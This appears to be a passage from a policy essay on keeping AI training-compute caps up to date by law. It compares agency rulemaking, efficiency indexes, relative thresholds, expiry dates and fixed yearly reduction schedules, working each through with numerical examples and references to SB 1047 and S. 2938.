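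The risk with a very broad delegation is that courts could strike it down. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't hand over its power to legislate, and must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground in only two cases, both in 1935, but Justice Gorsuch argued in 2019 for a stricter test in which Congress makes the policy decisions and the agency fills in details. Stating the law's purpose would help it pass either test. The Court has also upheld a delegation that affected criminal law. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), it allowed the attorney general to add drugs temporarily to the list of controlled substances, even though people could go to prison for making them.

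Even a clearly authorised agency may be too slow. It normally has to publish a proposal, collect public comments and answer them, which can take from several months to several years. White House review of important rules typically adds several months. Suppose a new cap took two years to issue. If efficiency tripled each year, the cap would be nine times too high when it took effect, and if efficiency rose sixfold each year, it would be 36 times too high, unless the agency had allowed for those gains in advance. Congress can shorten the procedure or set a deadline. These federal doctrines wouldn't govern a California agency applying a California statute, which the state's courts would interpret.

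### An index

A legislature could avoid yearly decisions by tying the cap to a measurement:

new cap = old cap ÷ measured gain in efficiency.

Nobody would need to propose or approve the change. But its accuracy would depend on the measurement, and published estimates of the yearly gain range from 3 to 60.

Suppose a cap starts at 10^27 FLOP, and each January a statistical office measures how far the compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score has fallen. Last year the least compute needed to reach that score was 3 × 10^25 FLOP. This year the best method that doesn't train for the test takes 10^25, a threefold gain, so the cap should fall to 3.3 × 10^26. But another developer has trained a model on questions similar to the benchmark's, and it reaches the score with 5 × 10^23. The office records a sixtyfold gain and the cap falls to 1.7 × 10^25, below the estimated compute for GPT-4. Companies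 around the world would have to cancel projects because of one model's result on one benchmark.

The following year the office notices the mistake. If methods have improved threefold again, the right cap is 1.1 × 10^26, so the current one has to rise nearly sevenfold. If the law allows increases, a dispute over benchmark questions can loosen a ban on dangerous AI, but if it doesn't, the mistake is permanent. Developers could also keep the cap high by hiding efficient methods.

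If the cap could fall no more than fourfold in a year, the faulty reading would have produced a cap of 2.5 × 10^26, which is close to correct. But the same limit would delay the response to a real sixtyfold breakthrough, when a rapid cut would matter most.

SB 1047 would have raised its $100 million cost floor each year in line with California consumer prices. Because computing was getting cheaper, even a fixed floor would have exempted larger models each year, and the adjustment would have exempted slightly larger ones still.

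### A line relative to the largest models

A relative threshold could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. This suits a reporting duty, which needs to cover the few leading models and drop the others as they fall behind. Longterm Wiki, a largely machine-written reference site, quotes forecasts that fixed thresholds will cover 100 to 200 models by 2028, compared with 14 to 16 for relative ones. These figures need checking against the original research, but it makes sense that fixed thresholds would cover more models. The regulator would still have to publish the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret.

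Maldonado wants Congress to go further and have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. This definition would follow the risk more closely than relative compute, but it would bring back the disputes about evaluations.

A relative limit suits a ban poorly because it rises whenever someone completes a larger run. If a law forbids any run more than twice as large as the biggest so far, each run at the limit doubles it, and after ten such runs the limit is about a thousand times higher. Such a law might appeal to someone who wants to slow AI development, because it limits the size of each step, but it doesn't permanently forbid any amount of compute. An illegal run, or one in a country outside the agreement, would also raise the limit for everybody.

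A ban on training runs above a tenth of the largest run has the opposite fault if "largest" means the largest in the past year. If the record is 10^27 FLOP, the limit is 10^26. The largest legal run the next year is then 10^26, which lowers the limit to 10^25. After eight years the limit would be 10^18, low enough to ban some spam filters. If "largest" means the largest ever, the limit stays at 10^26 unless someone breaks the law, so it works as a fixed cap.

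*Legal Considerations* describes another relative test, based on what regulators understand. American chemical law treats a substance as new if it isn't on the government's list of those already manufactured, and a law could similarly cover AI models until officials became familiar with them. This works for licensing, but under a training ban officials could never become familiar with the forbidden models, because nobody would be allowed to build one for them to study.

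### An expiry date

S. 2938 would end its testing programme after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The expiry date makes legislators return to the subject, but it doesn't keep the compute threshold up to date before then. If training efficiency tripled each year, a developer could match the ability of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP by the time the programme ended.

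An expiry date is dangerous for a ban because whatever the ban prohibited becomes legal by default. Opponents could end the ban by blocking a renewal vote instead of having to win a repeal vote, and developers could have their chips ready for the day it lapsed. SB 1047's default, which keeps the old threshold until the agency replaces it, would be safer, although an unchanged threshold also weakens every year.

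A legislature could instead write the reductions into the statute. A cap of 10^27 FLOP in 2027 might fall threefold each January, to 3.3 × 10^26 in 2028, 1.1 × 10^26 in 2029 and 3.7 × 10^25 in 2030. Developers would know the limit years ahead, and nobody could change it by tuning a model to a benchmark. If methods improved sixfold a year, the 2030 cap would be eight times too high, so an agency would still need explicit power to correct it. Eventually the schedule would reach MIRI's 10^24 FLOP and begin to affect universities. An expiry date would be more useful at that point if it applied only to the schedule. The ban would remain in force, and the cap would stop falling until legislators decided whether to lower it further.
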